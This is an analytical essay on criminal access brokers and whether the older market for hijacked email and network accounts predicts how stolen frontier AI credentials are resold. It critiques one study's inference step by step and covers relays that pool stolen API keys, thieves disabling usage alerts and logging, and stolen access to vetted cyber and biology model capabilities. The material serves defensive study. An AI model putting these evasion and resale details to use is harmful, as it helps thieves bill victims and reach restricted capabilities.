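# Access brokers and stolen AI credentials: does the market for hijacked accounts predict how frontier model access is resold and abused?

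## Access brokers, stolen AI credentials and the predictions to test

An initial access broker is a criminal who gains access to accounts or computer networks and sells it instead of using it. The US Department of Justice defines the term similarly and gives ransomware groups, which lock or steal a company's data and demand payment, as its example of a customer. An operator is anyone who uses stolen access for gain, whether or not they stole it themselves. In a two-role market, the thief sells the access to a separate operator.

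Access to the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, is now worth stealing too, because it is expensive and providers do not offer it in every country. Running AI models on someone else's account without permission, so that the owner gets the bill, is called LLMjacking, after "large language model", the kind of AI system behind most chatbots. It is less clear whether the trade in AI access resembles the older trade in hijacked accounts, with brokers on one side and operators on the other. Providers charge for AI use by the unit and can cut it off remotely, and either fact could change who steals access, who buys it and how long anyone waits.

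### What a broker sells

Access brokers sell anything from a username and password to a backdoor already installed in a corporate network. Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), an assessment of online crime by the EU's police agency, lists logins for remote-access services, firewalls and cloud environments among the goods. The price depends on the victim's sector, size, revenue and location, on how much the access permits and how durable it is, and on whether the buyer gets it exclusively. Brokers sell some credentials in bulk without checking that they work. Checked credentials come with details of the victim and are sometimes auctioned. Exclusive access costs more because criminals may otherwise sell the same data several times, and Europol notes that several criminals can end up attacking the same victim.

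Many stolen credentials come from infostealers, malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. A session token is data that keeps a user logged in, so anyone who copies it may be able to enter the account without a password. Many tokens stay valid for a long time, even if the user stops visiting the site. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes infostealers as a source of stolen data for the whole criminal market, from brokers to fraudsters.

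Specialisation pays because breaking into systems and making money from the access are different jobs. A broker looks for weak points across thousands of targets and takes whatever access it can get. The operator then has to work out what a particular victim will pay for, contact and pressure that victim, and launder the proceeds. Buying access saves ransomware crews time and effort, as the security company ZeroFox points out. Brokers with a steady arrangement with a ransomware group also benefit because they don't need to advertise, which gives them some protection when police close a marketplace, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Initial Access Brokers*.

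Criminals can also make money by sorting stolen accounts, without breaking in or committing the final fraud themselves. *Malware Finances and Operations* (2023), an academic study of criminal price lists, examined Genesis Market, a shop that sold access to infected devices. It found that the asking price was roughly $6.26 plus five cents for each compromised service on the device, so a machine with logins for 100 services would cost about $11. A buyer could pay $1 to $20 for a device, check which of the victim's accounts still worked, and resell those for $1 to $30 each.

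Even in the older trade, brokers are one of several supply routes. Europol also lists phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), infostealers, unpatched software and corrupt insiders, and says the choice usually depends on the ransomware operator's skills and preferences. Stolen AI access could therefore involve a mix of arrangements without departing much from precedent.

### Four ways to reach a frontier model

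Anthropic's current models illustrate all four. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the model of the same name as available to subscribers, developers who connect their own programs to it, and customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A sister model, Mythos 5.2, is open to approved applicants.

A subscriber logs in through a website or app and pays a fixed price. Anthropic's plans cap weekly use, and most also cap use in each five-hour window, though subscribers can buy extra credits. Someone who steals the login or its session token shares the capped allowance with the owner, who may notice it running out early. The thief can probably also read the owner's past conversations and uploaded files, which may be worth more than the model use.

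Developers reach the model through an API, an interface for programs. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service and bills the use to the key's owner. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* likens it to a credit card number, and the comparison is apt because whoever holds the key can use it without the owner's password. A thief can spend up to the account's limit. If the account runs on prepaid credit, the thief's requests stop working when the credit runs out, unless the owner has turned on automatic top-ups, which keep charging the owner's card.

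A cloud credential is a key or token for an account with a cloud company. Depending on its permissions, it may let the holder use models, rent computing power and create more keys. Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says a thief with a privileged developer account can create new API keys, switch on additional models, remove billing limits, and disable usage alerts and logging. A plain API key gives the thief only one way in, but a cloud credential with enough permissions can create others, which may keep working after the leaked credential is cancelled.

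Providers also reserve some models, or abilities within models, for customers they have vetted. Fable 5.2 redirects many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. Security teams can apply to Anthropic for advanced cyber capabilities on Mythos 5.2, and life scientists have a separate programme. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the same split in the previous release. A thief who steals this kind of access gets something they could not openly buy, whereas the other three routes mainly let the thief avoid paying for something on public sale. The natural buyer would be someone the vetting is meant to keep out.

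### How use becomes a bill

Providers charge developers by the token, a small chunk of text unrelated to the session tokens that keep users logged in. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model generates, can have different prices. Many models also produce reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI bills this as output although the customer never sees the text.

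Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose a program sends it a 3,000-word document and gets back a 750-word summary. That is about 4,000 tokens in and 1,000 out:

4,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.032 + $0.040 = $0.072

At about seven cents per request, a program sending ten requests a second, on an account whose limits allowed it, would make 864,000 requests in a day and run up a bill of about $62,000. If the model also generated 5,000 reasoning tokens per request, billed as output, each request would cost another 20 cents and the day's total would exceed $230,000. The thief has no reason to limit usage because someone else is billed for it.

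### Where the comparison with a mailbox may break

The best-studied stolen business account is an email account, and a mailbox differs from model access in at least three respects.

Metered access is billed by the amount used, so every unauthorised request leaves a record and a charge to the owner, whereas a thief who reads someone's email adds nothing to the owner's costs. In principle this makes AI theft much easier to notice, provided somebody checks the records or charges. Unit 42 observes that many providers set no limit on usage and tally and bill it at intervals, so a victim may not learn of the theft until the thief has used an enormous number of tokens.

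Access can also end without warning if someone revokes the key, token or account, which means cancelling it so that it no longer works. An employer can reset a mailbox password too, but AI providers have automated part of the job. When GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, detects a Claude key in a public repository, it notifies Anthropic, which deactivates the key without waiting for the owner. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* recommends giving keys an expiry date. A broker who holds a stolen key for a week in search of a better price may therefore have nothing left to sell, and a buyer has reason to pay little for any single key.

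The third difference probably affects the shape of the market most. Several fraudsters working in one mailbox will eventually get in each other's way or alarm the owner, but hundreds of people can send requests through one API key without noticing each other, up to the account's limits. A criminal can therefore keep the key and sell the use of it. A relay, also called a transfer station, LLM mixer or shadow API, is a service that passes customers' requests to AI models through accounts it controls. Pooling many keys or accounts behind one relay also makes revocation much less effective, because losing any one of them does not interrupt service. Many relay customers are ordinary developers looking for a discount, according to Unit 42, and they need not know where the access comes from. The mailbox trade has no obvious equivalent to these customers.

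### Four predictions

Shah, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Attacker Activity in Compromised Enterprise Accounts*, studied 159 hijacked business accounts and inferred from the pattern of logins that a two-role market might exist. If stolen AI access follows the same pattern, four things should be true of it:

1. The thief and the user are different parties.
2. There is a pause between the theft and the use.
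3. Much of the harm comes late enough that detection after several days still helps.
4. Users keep quiet and leave the account as they found it.

Cases in which one group both steals the credentials and runs the models on them would count against the prediction that thief and user are separate. If a relay owner buys keys from a thief, the case fits the prediction well, with the relay owner as operator. If the relay owner steals the keys, the case counts against the prediction despite the many customers, because no second criminal takes over the stolen access. Finding two parties does not prove a sale. Cisco Talos, the threat-research group at the network company Cisco, points out that state-backed hackers also pass access to one another, sometimes between units of the same government.

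The predicted pause is the hand-off time, the time between the first break-in and the first activity by a second party. A broker has to find a buyer, agree a price and deliver the access, which could plausibly take days for mailboxes. Heavy use within minutes or hours of the theft would count against the prediction, but a single small request would not, because the thief may only be testing whether the key works. A long gap is weak evidence unless investigators can tell whether a new party arrived at the end of it, because stolen passwords also sit unread in large batches of infostealer data. The prediction could also fail even if one party steals the access and another uses it, because an automated shop could sell a key to a stranger in seconds.

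Late detection concerns dwell time, which is how long an intruder has access before being detected. In a hijacked mailbox, the worst damage may come from one fraudulent message sent days after the break-in, and an owner who notices the intruder before then avoids it. On a metered AI account, the charges accumulate continuously. If a thief would spend at a steady rate for T days and the owner stops it after d days, the owner avoids 1 − d/T of the bill. Stopping a ten-day run after three days therefore saves 70 per cent, but if the account hits its limit within a day, stopping it after three days saves nothing. The test is whether the bill is concentrated in the first hours. If someone uses the stolen access to attack third parties, the relevant date for that harm is the date of the attack, which may fall well before or well after most of the charges.

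An intruder in a mailbox has an obvious reason to stay quiet, since changing the password would lock out the owner and reveal the intrusion. With AI access, the two parts of the prediction, quiet use and an unchanged account, can fail separately. Sudden, enormous consumption would count against quiet use even if the thief changed no settings. New keys, additional models or higher spending limits would count against an unchanged account, even if consumption were modest. So would turning off usage alerts, even though the thief does it to stay unnoticed. However, a thief who expects to lose a key by tomorrow has little to gain from discretion today.

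## The 2020 study of 159 hijacked business accounts

The four predictions all come from one paper, by Shah and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, Columbia University and the email-security company Barracuda Networks. The team had login records but never saw anyone sell an account. They found long gaps in the intruders' activity, after which logins often came from somewhere new, and suggested that a buyer had taken over. The value of the predictions depends partly on how sound that inference is.

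### Telling the intruder from the owner

The researchers started with 989 hijacked accounts at 120 organisations, all Barracuda customers. For each account, Barracuda's software had flagged at least one login or email as malicious, and the organisation's own IT or security staff had confirmed the break-in. The accounts ran on Microsoft's Office 365, which records each login, each application a user opens and operations such as password resets. The accounts produced 927,822 log entries between August 2019 and late January 2020.

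An owner and an intruder both use a hijacked account, and the log does not record which of them is logging in. The researchers wrote a rule to separate them. For each account they took the date of Barracuda's first flag and went back to the month that ended a month earlier, when they assumed the intruder had not yet arrived. They listed the countries, the states or provinces and the devices from which the owner had logged in during that month. Then they applied the rule to every login from one month before the flag to one month after it:

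- A login from a new country counts as the attacker's.
- A login from a familiar country but a new state or province counts as the attacker's only if the device is also new.
- Any other login counts as the owner's.

If an employee always logs in from Illinois on the same phone and office computer, a login from Japan counts as the attacker's under the rule, whatever the device. A login from Missouri counts as the owner's if it comes from the usual phone and as the attacker's if it comes from an unfamiliar laptop. Any login from Illinois counts as the owner's, even if an intruder makes it on an unfamiliar device.

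The rule works only on accounts with a history, and 276 had none because their employers had signed up with Barracuda too recently. It identified attacker logins in 653 of the other 713 accounts. These 653 belonged to 111 organisations, but six organisations held 68 per cent of them and one held 206, possibly because a few attackers had compromised accounts there in bulk. To stop those attackers dominating the results, the researchers grouped the accounts by organisation and month of first attacker login, then drew one at random from each group, which left 159 accounts.

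This was a sensible precaution, but it means that an organisation with 200 hijacked accounts in one month contributes one account to the sample, the same as an organisation with a single hijacked account. If attackers who hijack many accounts at one organisation behave differently from other attackers, the study's percentages will not match those for all hijacked accounts.

The researchers tested the rule by checking 54 sessions from 20 accounts by other means. A session meant all logins sharing an internet address and a device. They looked for phishing emails sent within five hours of a login, suspicious mail-forwarding rules, impossibly fast travel between login locations, and connections through Tor, a network that hides where its users are. Of the 34 sessions the rule had assigned to attackers, 32 were correct, a precision of 94 per cent. The other two belonged to the accounts' owners,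 who had 13 sessions in all. The paper reports the false-positive rate as 11 per cent, but its counts give 2/13, or 15 per cent.

Those results depend partly on judgement. The four checks failed to confirm seven of the 34 attacker sessions, so the researchers examined those seven by hand and decided that five did belong to attackers. Without those five, precision would have been 27/34, or 79 per cent. The researchers' reasons look sound. In one case, the owner would have had to make three round trips between two countries in three and a half weeks.

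The rule's misses are a bigger concern. Nine of the 20 sessions it assigned to owners were attackers', so it missed 22 per cent of the 41 attacker sessions in the test. The researchers also looked at ten of the 60 accounts in which the rule had found no attacker. In six, the intruder had logged in only from states the owner normally used. The 159 accounts therefore under-represent intruders who make their logins appear to come from the owner's usual locations.

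### How long the intruders stayed active

Shah and colleagues measured the time between the first and last logins that the rule attributed to an attacker. It was at least a day in 81 of the 159 accounts (51 per cent) and at least a week in 37 per cent.

This only approximates dwell time. It may understate how long the access lasted, because an intruder may have a working password before the first login and after the last. The logs also run for a month past Barracuda's first flag, so some of the activity may have come after that flag. The figures therefore don't show that 37 per cent of the intruders went unnoticed for a week.

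Late detection helps only if attackers both stay in accounts for a long time and do their harm late. The evidence on timing comes from 11 accounts that sent at least one email Barracuda flagged as phishing. In seven of them, the first phishing email went out more than three days after the first attacker login, so removing the attacker on the third day would have prevented the phishing. In the other four, it went out within a day.

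Seven out of 11 is compatible with a true share from about 30 to 90 per cent. Phishing is also only one kind of harm. In 78 per cent of the 159 accounts, the attackers opened only email applications, and an intruder who copies confidential messages at the first login has done that damage before a slow detector can help. The study therefore provides limited support for predicting late harm in mailboxes, and even less for AI keys.

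*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) describes a probable account hijacking in which phishing went on for about a week. The researchers classed the case as a hijacking partly because its length matched earlier findings that hijackings last for days or weeks, so it can't count as independent evidence that hijackers stay that long. It also has no bearing on whether a second party was involved.

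### From gaps in the log to two parties

The inference starts from the longest gap between consecutive attacker logins in each account, which was a day or more in 74 of the 159 accounts (47 per cent). The paper gives this percentage correctly once but later prints 53 per cent for the same 74 accounts, which is the share with shorter gaps.

In another 78 accounts, all the attacker's activity fell within a single day. Shah and colleagues attribute these to attackers who broke in and used the account themselves, though they acknowledge that some organisations may have responded quickly.

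For the 74 accounts with long gaps, the researchers asked whether the logins before and after the gap looked like the work of the same people. They used Jaccard similarity, which measures how much two sets overlap. It is the number of items found in both sets divided by the number found in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an intruder logs in from Texas and Ohio before the gap, and the logins after it come from Ohio, Ontario and Bavaria. One of the four places appears in both sets, so the similarity is 1/4, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets.

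The researchers calculated this separately for states or provinces, internet providers and devices. In 50 of the 74 accounts, the scores for both place and provider were 0.3 or lower. They concluded that these 50 accounts, 31 per cent of the sample, probably had two sets of attackers, and suggested that the gap might be the time it took to complete a sale. Device scores followed a different pattern, partly, the researchers thought, because they had removed version numbers from the data, which made different devices look alike. They left devices out of the criterion.

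The paper describes two patterns that together cover 81 per cent of the accounts. The remainder follows from its counts:

| Attacker activity | Accounts | Share of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| All within one day | 78 | 49% |
| A day or more, but no gap as long as a day | 7 | 4% |
| Gap of a day or more, with place or provider scoring above 0.3 | 24 | 15% |
| Gap of a day or more, with place and provider both at 0.3 or below | 50 | 31% |

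The two middle rows together contain 31 accounts that fit neither pattern. The 24 with long gaps are a problem for the theory, because the intruder may have left and come back. They make up about a third of all accounts with long gaps, so a pause alone is poor evidence of a sale.

A specialist buyer who takes over after the gap might be expected to use the account more than the thief did. To test this, Shah and colleagues divided the number of different Office 365 applications the attacker opened by the number of hours in which the attacker was active. The rate was higher after the gap in 30 of the 50 accounts. This is weak evidence, since 50 tosses of a fair coin produce 30 or more heads about one time in ten. The measure is also a poor guide to harm, because a fraudster who spends a week in one mailbox preparing a false invoice opens only one application over many hours and so gets a low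 score.

The paper concludes only that a specialised market "might exist". The researchers found that in 31 per cent of the sampled accounts, logins after the longest gap came from mostly different places and providers than those before it. In a summary of the findings, however, Barracuda (2020) stated as fact that in 31 per cent of the compromises one set of attackers breaks into accounts and then sells the access to another.

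### Other ways to produce the same pattern

A single intruder could produce this pattern by changing networks. Place and provider are both inferred from the internet address, so they are not independent clues. Switching between proxy services, which relay traffic to hide its origin, can change both at once.

Shah and colleagues tried to answer this objection in an appendix. For each of the 74 accounts, they divided the number of different states or provinces after the gap by the number of different hours in which logins occurred. A proxy that keeps changing location should give a high ratio. The ratio was at most 1 for 85 per cent of accounts and below 1 for 45 per cent, so they concluded that the attackers' locations were fairly stable.

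But an intruder who logs in during three different hours from three different states has a ratio of 3/3 = 1, as does one who logs in only once, so a ratio of exactly 1 is not evidence of stability. Subtracting the two percentages gives about 40 per cent of the accounts, or 30 of the 74, with a ratio of exactly 1. Only a ratio below 1, which 45 per cent of the accounts had, shows that an attacker used the same place in more than one hour.

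The test also leaves out the logins before the gap. The appendix helps to rule out constantly changing addresses in some of the accounts, but an intruder who changed connections only once, using one steady connection in the first week and another in the second, would pass the test and still look like two people.

Evidence from Google makes the single-intruder explanation more plausible. Bursztein, Benko and colleagues (2014), in *Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion*, studied hijackers who worked through Google accounts by hand. The hijackers tried fewer than ten accounts from each internet address on average, which made them hard to distinguish from ordinary users. The researchers briefly watched five of them, who started at about the same time each day, took the same one-hour lunch break and did little at weekends. The five used different internet addresses but the same tools, and shared some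 phone numbers.

Each of the five worked on different victims, so they were not passing accounts to one another, but the example does show that one organised group can use many addresses. A weekend break can also exceed the one-day threshold without any sale of the account. A hijacker who stops at five on Friday and resumes at nine on Monday leaves a gap of 64 hours. If the hijacker has a new connection on Monday, the account may be counted among the 50.

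Two thieves could also break into the same account independently. Shah and colleagues found 31 of their 159 accounts in data from breaches of other websites (the match with the 31 unclassified accounts is a coincidence). If an employee had used the same password at work, everyone with a copy of that data would have had it. Li, Ranieri and colleagues (2017), in *Data breaches, phishing, or malware?*, counted 1.9 billion usernames and passwords from breaches that criminals were trading on forums.

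Two criminals might buy the same list of stolen data two weeks apart and log in from different places. The account would show a long gap followed by a change of location, but the gap would not measure a hand-off, because the first intruder never dealt with the second. Both would still be using data stolen by someone else. A test could check whether the 31 exposed accounts showed the two-party pattern more often than the other 128, but the paper does not make that comparison.

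Many criminals can get access to the same account without anyone paying for it. Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini (2016), in *What Happens After You Are Pwnd*, leaked the passwords of decoy Gmail accounts on public text-sharing sites and criminal forums, and found that several criminals could be using the same account at once. Sellers on forums also give away a few working accounts to advertise larger collections.

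The labelling rule can also create the pattern by mistake. An intruder might log in from abroad on Monday, through a proxy in the owner's home state from Tuesday to Thursday, and from abroad again on Friday. The rule assigns the middle three days to the owner, so an intruder who was active every day appears to have gone four days between logins. The rule also excludes from the comparison any familiar place that the intruder used both before and after the gap, which can lower the similarity score.

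The opposite mistake may be worse. If the owner takes a business trip a week after a real break-in and the rule assigns it to the attacker, the log will show a long gap followed by a new place and a new provider. The researchers tested 20 accounts, checking at most two attacker-labelled sessions in each, and found two errors, each in a different account. In one of them, the owner's employer had offices in the supposedly suspicious country. If one account in ten contained such an error, that would be about 16 of the 159. Only some of those errors would come after a long gap, and 20 accounts are too few for a firm estimate, but 16 is not negligible compared with 50.

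Shah and colleagues calculated similarity only for the 74 accounts with long gaps, so they had no baseline for how similar one intruder's logins normally are. They could have created one by splitting the activity in each short-lived account at its longest gap and comparing the two halves in the same way. If attackers they considered to be acting alone also often scored below 0.3, a low score would mean very little.

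The 31 per cent figure is still not an upper limit. A buyer who uses the same proxy service as the seller may look like the same person. An automated shop could resell an account within hours, which would put the account among the 78 that the researchers attribute to a single attacker. Some of those 78 owners may also have regained control before the thief found a buyer. Criminals probably did sell some of these accounts, given how well established the broker trade is, but the logs aren't enough to identify which ones or to estimate the share reliably. Ransomware investigators can sometimes recognise both the seller and the buyer by their tools, so they can better tell when access changed hands.

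### What happens to stolen personal accounts

Onaolapo and colleagues came closer to observing a resale in their decoy experiment, because they controlled who received each password. They set up 100 Gmail accounts for employees of an invented company, filled them with adapted messages from the energy company Enron, and watched them for about seven months. They leaked 50 passwords on text-sharing sites and 30 on forums. They exposed the other 20 to password-stealing malware by logging in on computers they had deliberately infected. Only the criminals running the malware had those 20 passwords, unless they passed them on.

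At first, visitors to the accounts in the malware group did little more than log in. About 30 days after the theft, and again after about 100, bursts of new visitors searched the mailboxes for sensitive information. The researchers suggest that the thieves may have sold the accounts to people who then looked for something valuable. A sale would fit both the long pause and the use of the accounts by someone other than the thieves.

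The researchers acknowledge that the same thieves could also have returned to accounts they had set aside. Location can't show whether they did, because all but one of the 57 visits to the malware group's accounts came through Tor. The change from checking passwords to searching mailboxes is still better evidence of a new party than a change of address alone, because it concerns what the visitors did, but it comes from only 20 accounts.

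Criminals acted on phished passwords much faster. Bursztein and colleagues entered a different decoy password on each of 200 phishing pages and recorded when someone first tried to use it. Criminals tried 20 per cent of the passwords within half an hour and half within seven hours. In real hijackings, they spent an average of three minutes deciding whether an account was worth exploiting and, if it was, another 15 to 20 minutes looking for ways to make money from it. This pace leaves little time to find a buyer and agree a price, although the first login could also come from a broker testing the password before selling it.

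The pause therefore seems to depend heavily on how the password was stolen. A phishing crew receives a few new passwords at a time, and these may stop working once victims become suspicious. A malware operator may collect far more passwords than anyone can use at once, and the victims have no obvious reason to change them. Shah's sample probably mixes several kinds of theft, so it may have no typical pause.

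Hijackings of personal accounts also seem at first to be much shorter. In *Consequences of Connectivity*, Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014) identified nearly 14 million hijacked Twitter accounts from ten months of posts in 2013, and found that 60 per cent of the hijackings lasted a single day and 90 per cent lasted fewer than five days. Shah and colleagues contrast this with the 37 per cent of business accounts in which attackers were active for a week or more.

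However, the Twitter researchers counted the days on which an account posted spam, while the business study measured the time between logins, including logins where the intruder did nothing visible. The Twitter researchers describe their result as a minimum because criminals may hold stolen accounts in reserve. A criminal who tested a stolen Twitter password on 1 March and posted spam only on 22 March would count as a one-day hijacking in the Twitter study, but could count as active for three weeks under the business study's method.

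How an intruder uses the account may matter as much as who owns it. The victim's followers can see spam on Twitter, and when someone deleted it, half the time they did so within an hour. An intruder who only reads email gives the victim's contacts nothing to notice. Someone running a stolen AI key at full speed is more like the Twitter spammer than the email reader, as long as somebody is watching the usage figures.

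The password records most strongly support the fourth prediction, that intruders keep quiet and leave the account alone. Shah and colleagues found password changes close to attacker activity in only two of the 159 accounts, and found no case of an attacker granting a new application access to the account. The attackers may still have changed other settings, such as mail-forwarding rules. The researchers used suspicious forwarding rules to help identify attackers when testing their method, but did not report how many of the 159 accounts had them.

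Intruders in personal accounts were often less discreet. In the experiment by Onaolapo and colleagues, criminals changed the passwords of 36 of the 100 decoy accounts, though none of the 36 were in the malware group. The intruders in that group, who had stolen the passwords themselves or perhaps bought them from the thieves, were more careful than those who had found passwords for free on public sites. This is consistent with the idea that criminals protect access they have paid for, but the malware operators may also have been more skilled.

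Hijackers of Google accounts often locked owners out so that the owners could not warn friends about a request for money. The scam usually took at least one or two days, because the friend had to reply and then receive payment instructions. Other hijackers let the owner keep using the account and hid the replies. In a sample from November 2012, Bursztein and colleagues found that hijackers had set up forwarding rules in 15 per cent of accounts and changed the reply address in 26 per cent.

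Hijackers changed these habits quickly once the habits no longer helped them. In October 2011, 46 per cent of the victims whose passwords the hijackers had changed also lost large numbers of emails, which made it harder for them to contact friends after recovering the account. Google then gave victims a way to restore deleted messages and contacts, and by November 2012 the figure had fallen to 1.6 per cent.

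## How ransomware groups get access from brokers and partners

The trade in access to company networks has left much better evidence than the mailbox study had. Brokers advertise on forums that security companies monitor, and leaks and court cases have exposed some private deals.

The evidence suggests that ransomware groups get access from brokers in two ways. In an open sale, the broker breaks in and then has to find a buyer. In a standing partnership, the broker and the ransomware group agree on terms before the break-in, so there is no pause to look for a buyer.

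### What a listing contains

Brokers need to attract buyers without alerting the victim, so they often leave out the company's name and give its country, industry and annual revenue instead. Some sellers do name the victim. *Inside RAMP*, Comparitech's analysis of a leaked database from a Russian-language ransomware forum, lists thread titles that named a Ghanaian bank and Toyota's operations in Brazil. Searchlight Cyber, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes an auction in which bidding opened at 15 bitcoin and rose in steps of one, though a buyer could pay 20 to buy outright. The seller refused to deal with anyone who had "no reputation".

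Listings also describe how the buyer would get in and what they could do once inside. *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, covers 530 sale threads on five forums from the second half of 2025. The most common offers were remote-desktop access, which lets someone control an office computer from elsewhere, and logins for virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted connections staff use to reach a company's systems from home. Where sellers gave a privilege level, 43 per cent offered an ordinary user's account on the network and 32 per cent offered a domain administrator's account, which controls the whole network. About 31 per cent of listings concerned the United States.

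### How brokers set their prices

Of the price factors that Europol lists, the victim's revenue matters most, according to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), because it indicates how large a ransom the buyer could demand. Access to victims in North America, Western Europe and Australia costs more, as does access to government and healthcare organisations. ZeroFox gives these typical prices:

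| Access | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Low-privilege VPN or similar remote access | $100–2,000 |
| Ordinary user account on the network | $500–5,000 |
| Administrator of a single computer | $1,000–10,000 |
| Domain administrator | about $8,167 on average |
| Large company or critical sector | $50,000–100,000 or more |

Other data fit this account only loosely. In its *Threat Spotlight*, the security company Flare examined sales on a forum called Exploit and found that access to US companies cost no more than access to companies elsewhere. Rapid7 found that the average revenue that sellers on the same forum claimed for their victims fell from about $314 million to $58 million in a year, while the average asking price rose sixfold. Rapid7's latest sample has only 53 threads, so a few unusual listings could account for much of these changes.

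Rapid7 found an average asking price of $113,275 across all five forums, up from $2,726 a year earlier. Much of the rise probably comes from a change in the sample. The earlier survey covered three forums, and the later one added RAMP and DarkForums. DarkForums had by far the highest asking prices, while RAMP averaged about $6,400. If every thread had a price and the other forums matched RAMP's average, the 221 DarkForums threads would have to average about $260,000 to produce the overall average. RAMP's average largely reflects two sellers, who posted 79 per cent of its threads.

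The earlier average was also a poor indicator of the typical listing price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market* notes that 39 per cent of those offers were priced between $500 and $1,000.

ZeroFox found the opposite trend. Median prices for every type of access fell over three years, and the average for lower-tier access dropped from about $1,427 in early 2023 to under $500 in early 2026. The share of listings for companies with revenue of at least $100 million also fell, from 38 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Rapid7's view that brokers have moved to bigger targets. ZeroFox's medians are probably the better guide to the trend, because a few very high asking prices barely affect them.

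Payment records give a rough check on the asking prices. The Record reported that the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to brokers in 2025. If each of Rapid7's 530 threads had led to one sale at the average asking price, brokers would have earned $60 million from those threads alone. The Chainalysis figure is a minimum, according to BeInCrypto, but many of the most expensive listings probably sold for much less than the asking price or never sold.

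Estimates of volume vary just as widely. ZeroFox counted 1,952 network listings in 2025. Intel 471's *How initial access offers power intrusions and ransomware* (2025) counts 4,878 offers in the year to May 2025, but this includes stolen credentials as well as network access. ZeroFox's quarterly count fell from 620 at the start of 2025 to about 370 a year later. ZeroFox attributes the fall mainly to brokers moving into private channels, and the share of listings that mentioned private or encrypted messaging did rise, from 2.2 per cent in 2023 to 11.6 per cent in 2025. But police also closed several big forums, and some of the missing sales may have stopped rather than moved.

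The closest academic studies cover goods that are cheaper than network access. Campobasso and Allodi (2023) followed a Russian market for stolen user profiles for 161 days and collected data on profiles that had sold. They estimated sales of up to 700 profiles and $4,000 a day, or about $6 a profile. *Malware Finances and Operations* found a similar median asking price of $5 at Genesis Market. An ordinary AI login is probably more like these bulk goods than like access to a company's whole network, because a chatbot subscription can't be held for ransom.

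### Why buyers and sellers need to trust each other

A buyer can't fully check stolen access before receiving it, and neither side can sue. Marjanov, Ioannidis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Ice*, use stolen credit cards to explain how this can ruin a market. They suppose that a fresh set of cards is worth £4,000 to the seller and £5,000 to the buyer, while a stale set is worth £1,500 and £3,000. Buyers can't tell the two apart but know that 40 per cent of sets are fresh. The most they will pay is the average value to them:

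0.4 × £5,000 + 0.6 × £3,000 = £3,800

Sellers of fresh cards want at least £4,000, so they withdraw when buyers offer less. Buyers realise that only stale cards are left and offer no more than £3,000. The fresh cards go unsold even though buyers value them more than sellers do. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a bad used car. Network access carries the same risk, since the victim may close it at any time.

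Forums offer several remedies for cheating. With escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer has received what was promised. Cyjax's *Initial Access Brokers Explained* describes both escrow and "people's courts", where a trader who has lost money to a cheat can appeal to the forum's administrators. On Hack Forums, a large general marketplace for hackers, administrators may punish a cheat but don't refund the victim. Traders there and elsewhere also rate each other, but so many ratings are positive that it is hard to choose between established traders. Marjanov and colleagues, who studied 343,921 contracts on Hack Forums, cite two earlier studies in which more than 80 per cent and more than 98 per cent of ratings were positive.

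Newcomers have no ratings. On Hack Forums, they often compensated by making the details of their contracts public, and did so less once they had built up a record. A broker selling access to a company can't do this as easily, because publishing the details might alert the victim.

Exclusivity is especially hard to guarantee. According to ReliaQuest, sellers on Russian-language forums tend to sell to only one buyer, while those on English-language markets often sell the same item repeatedly. A seller who promises exclusivity can still resell the item, and escrow gives little protection if the resale happens after the first buyer has paid.

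A broker and a ransomware group that work together regularly can do without many of these safeguards, because either would lose future income by cheating. If the broker also gets a share of the ransom, the broker earns nothing from access that doesn't work.

### From a fee to a share of the ransom

A broker can earn much more from a share of the ransom than from a flat fee. Aleksei Volkov, a Russian broker who worked with the Yanluowang ransomware group, at first charged $1,000 per network and later took a percentage, according to Cyberwarzone's *Russian Initial Access Broker Pleads Guilty in US for Yanluowang Ransomware Attacks*. When one victim paid $500,000, Volkov received $94,259, or 19 per cent. When another paid $1 million, he received $162,220, or 16 per cent, which was about 162 times his flat fee.

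Taking a share of the ransom also makes a broker harder to distinguish from the operator. Volkov admitted to the US Department of Justice that the conspirators had hacked networks, deployed ransomware and divided the ransoms among themselves. ITPro's *Russian sentenced to jail for his part in ransomware attacks* reports that a court sentenced him to 81 months in prison.

Ransomware groups buy access or share profits with the people who supply it, and sometimes do both at once. In November 2021 a senior member of the Conti group advertised for access to companies in five countries, offering either to buy it or to share the profits. That person later led another group, Black Basta, which had its own members responsible for finding access but also bid on a forum listing in October 2023. Intel 471 pieced this together partly from a leak of more than 197,000 Black Basta chat messages. *Money Over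 Morals* (2023), a study of Conti, reports that some ransomware groups have their own access brokers. Comparitech found a seller on RAMP who offered access to companies and also ran a ransomware programme.

Intel 471 also compared the companies it could identify in its 4,878 brokers' offers with the victims that ransomware groups named on their websites up to 100 days later. It found 70 possible matches, about 1.4 per cent of the offers. The true share of offers that led to attacks is probably higher, since many listings don't identify the victim and ransomware groups don't name everyone they attack. But some of the 70 may be coincidences, because a company that one criminal can break into may attract others.

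On average, 19 days passed between the offer and the naming of the victim. That period includes the buyer's work inside the network and any ransom negotiation, so it is much longer than the sale itself would take. KELA's *From Initial Access to Ransomware Attack*, written when Conti was still buying access, put the average sale at one to three days. Comparitech found that enquiries arrived within hours when a RAMP broker listed access to a South Korean company with $16 billion in revenue.

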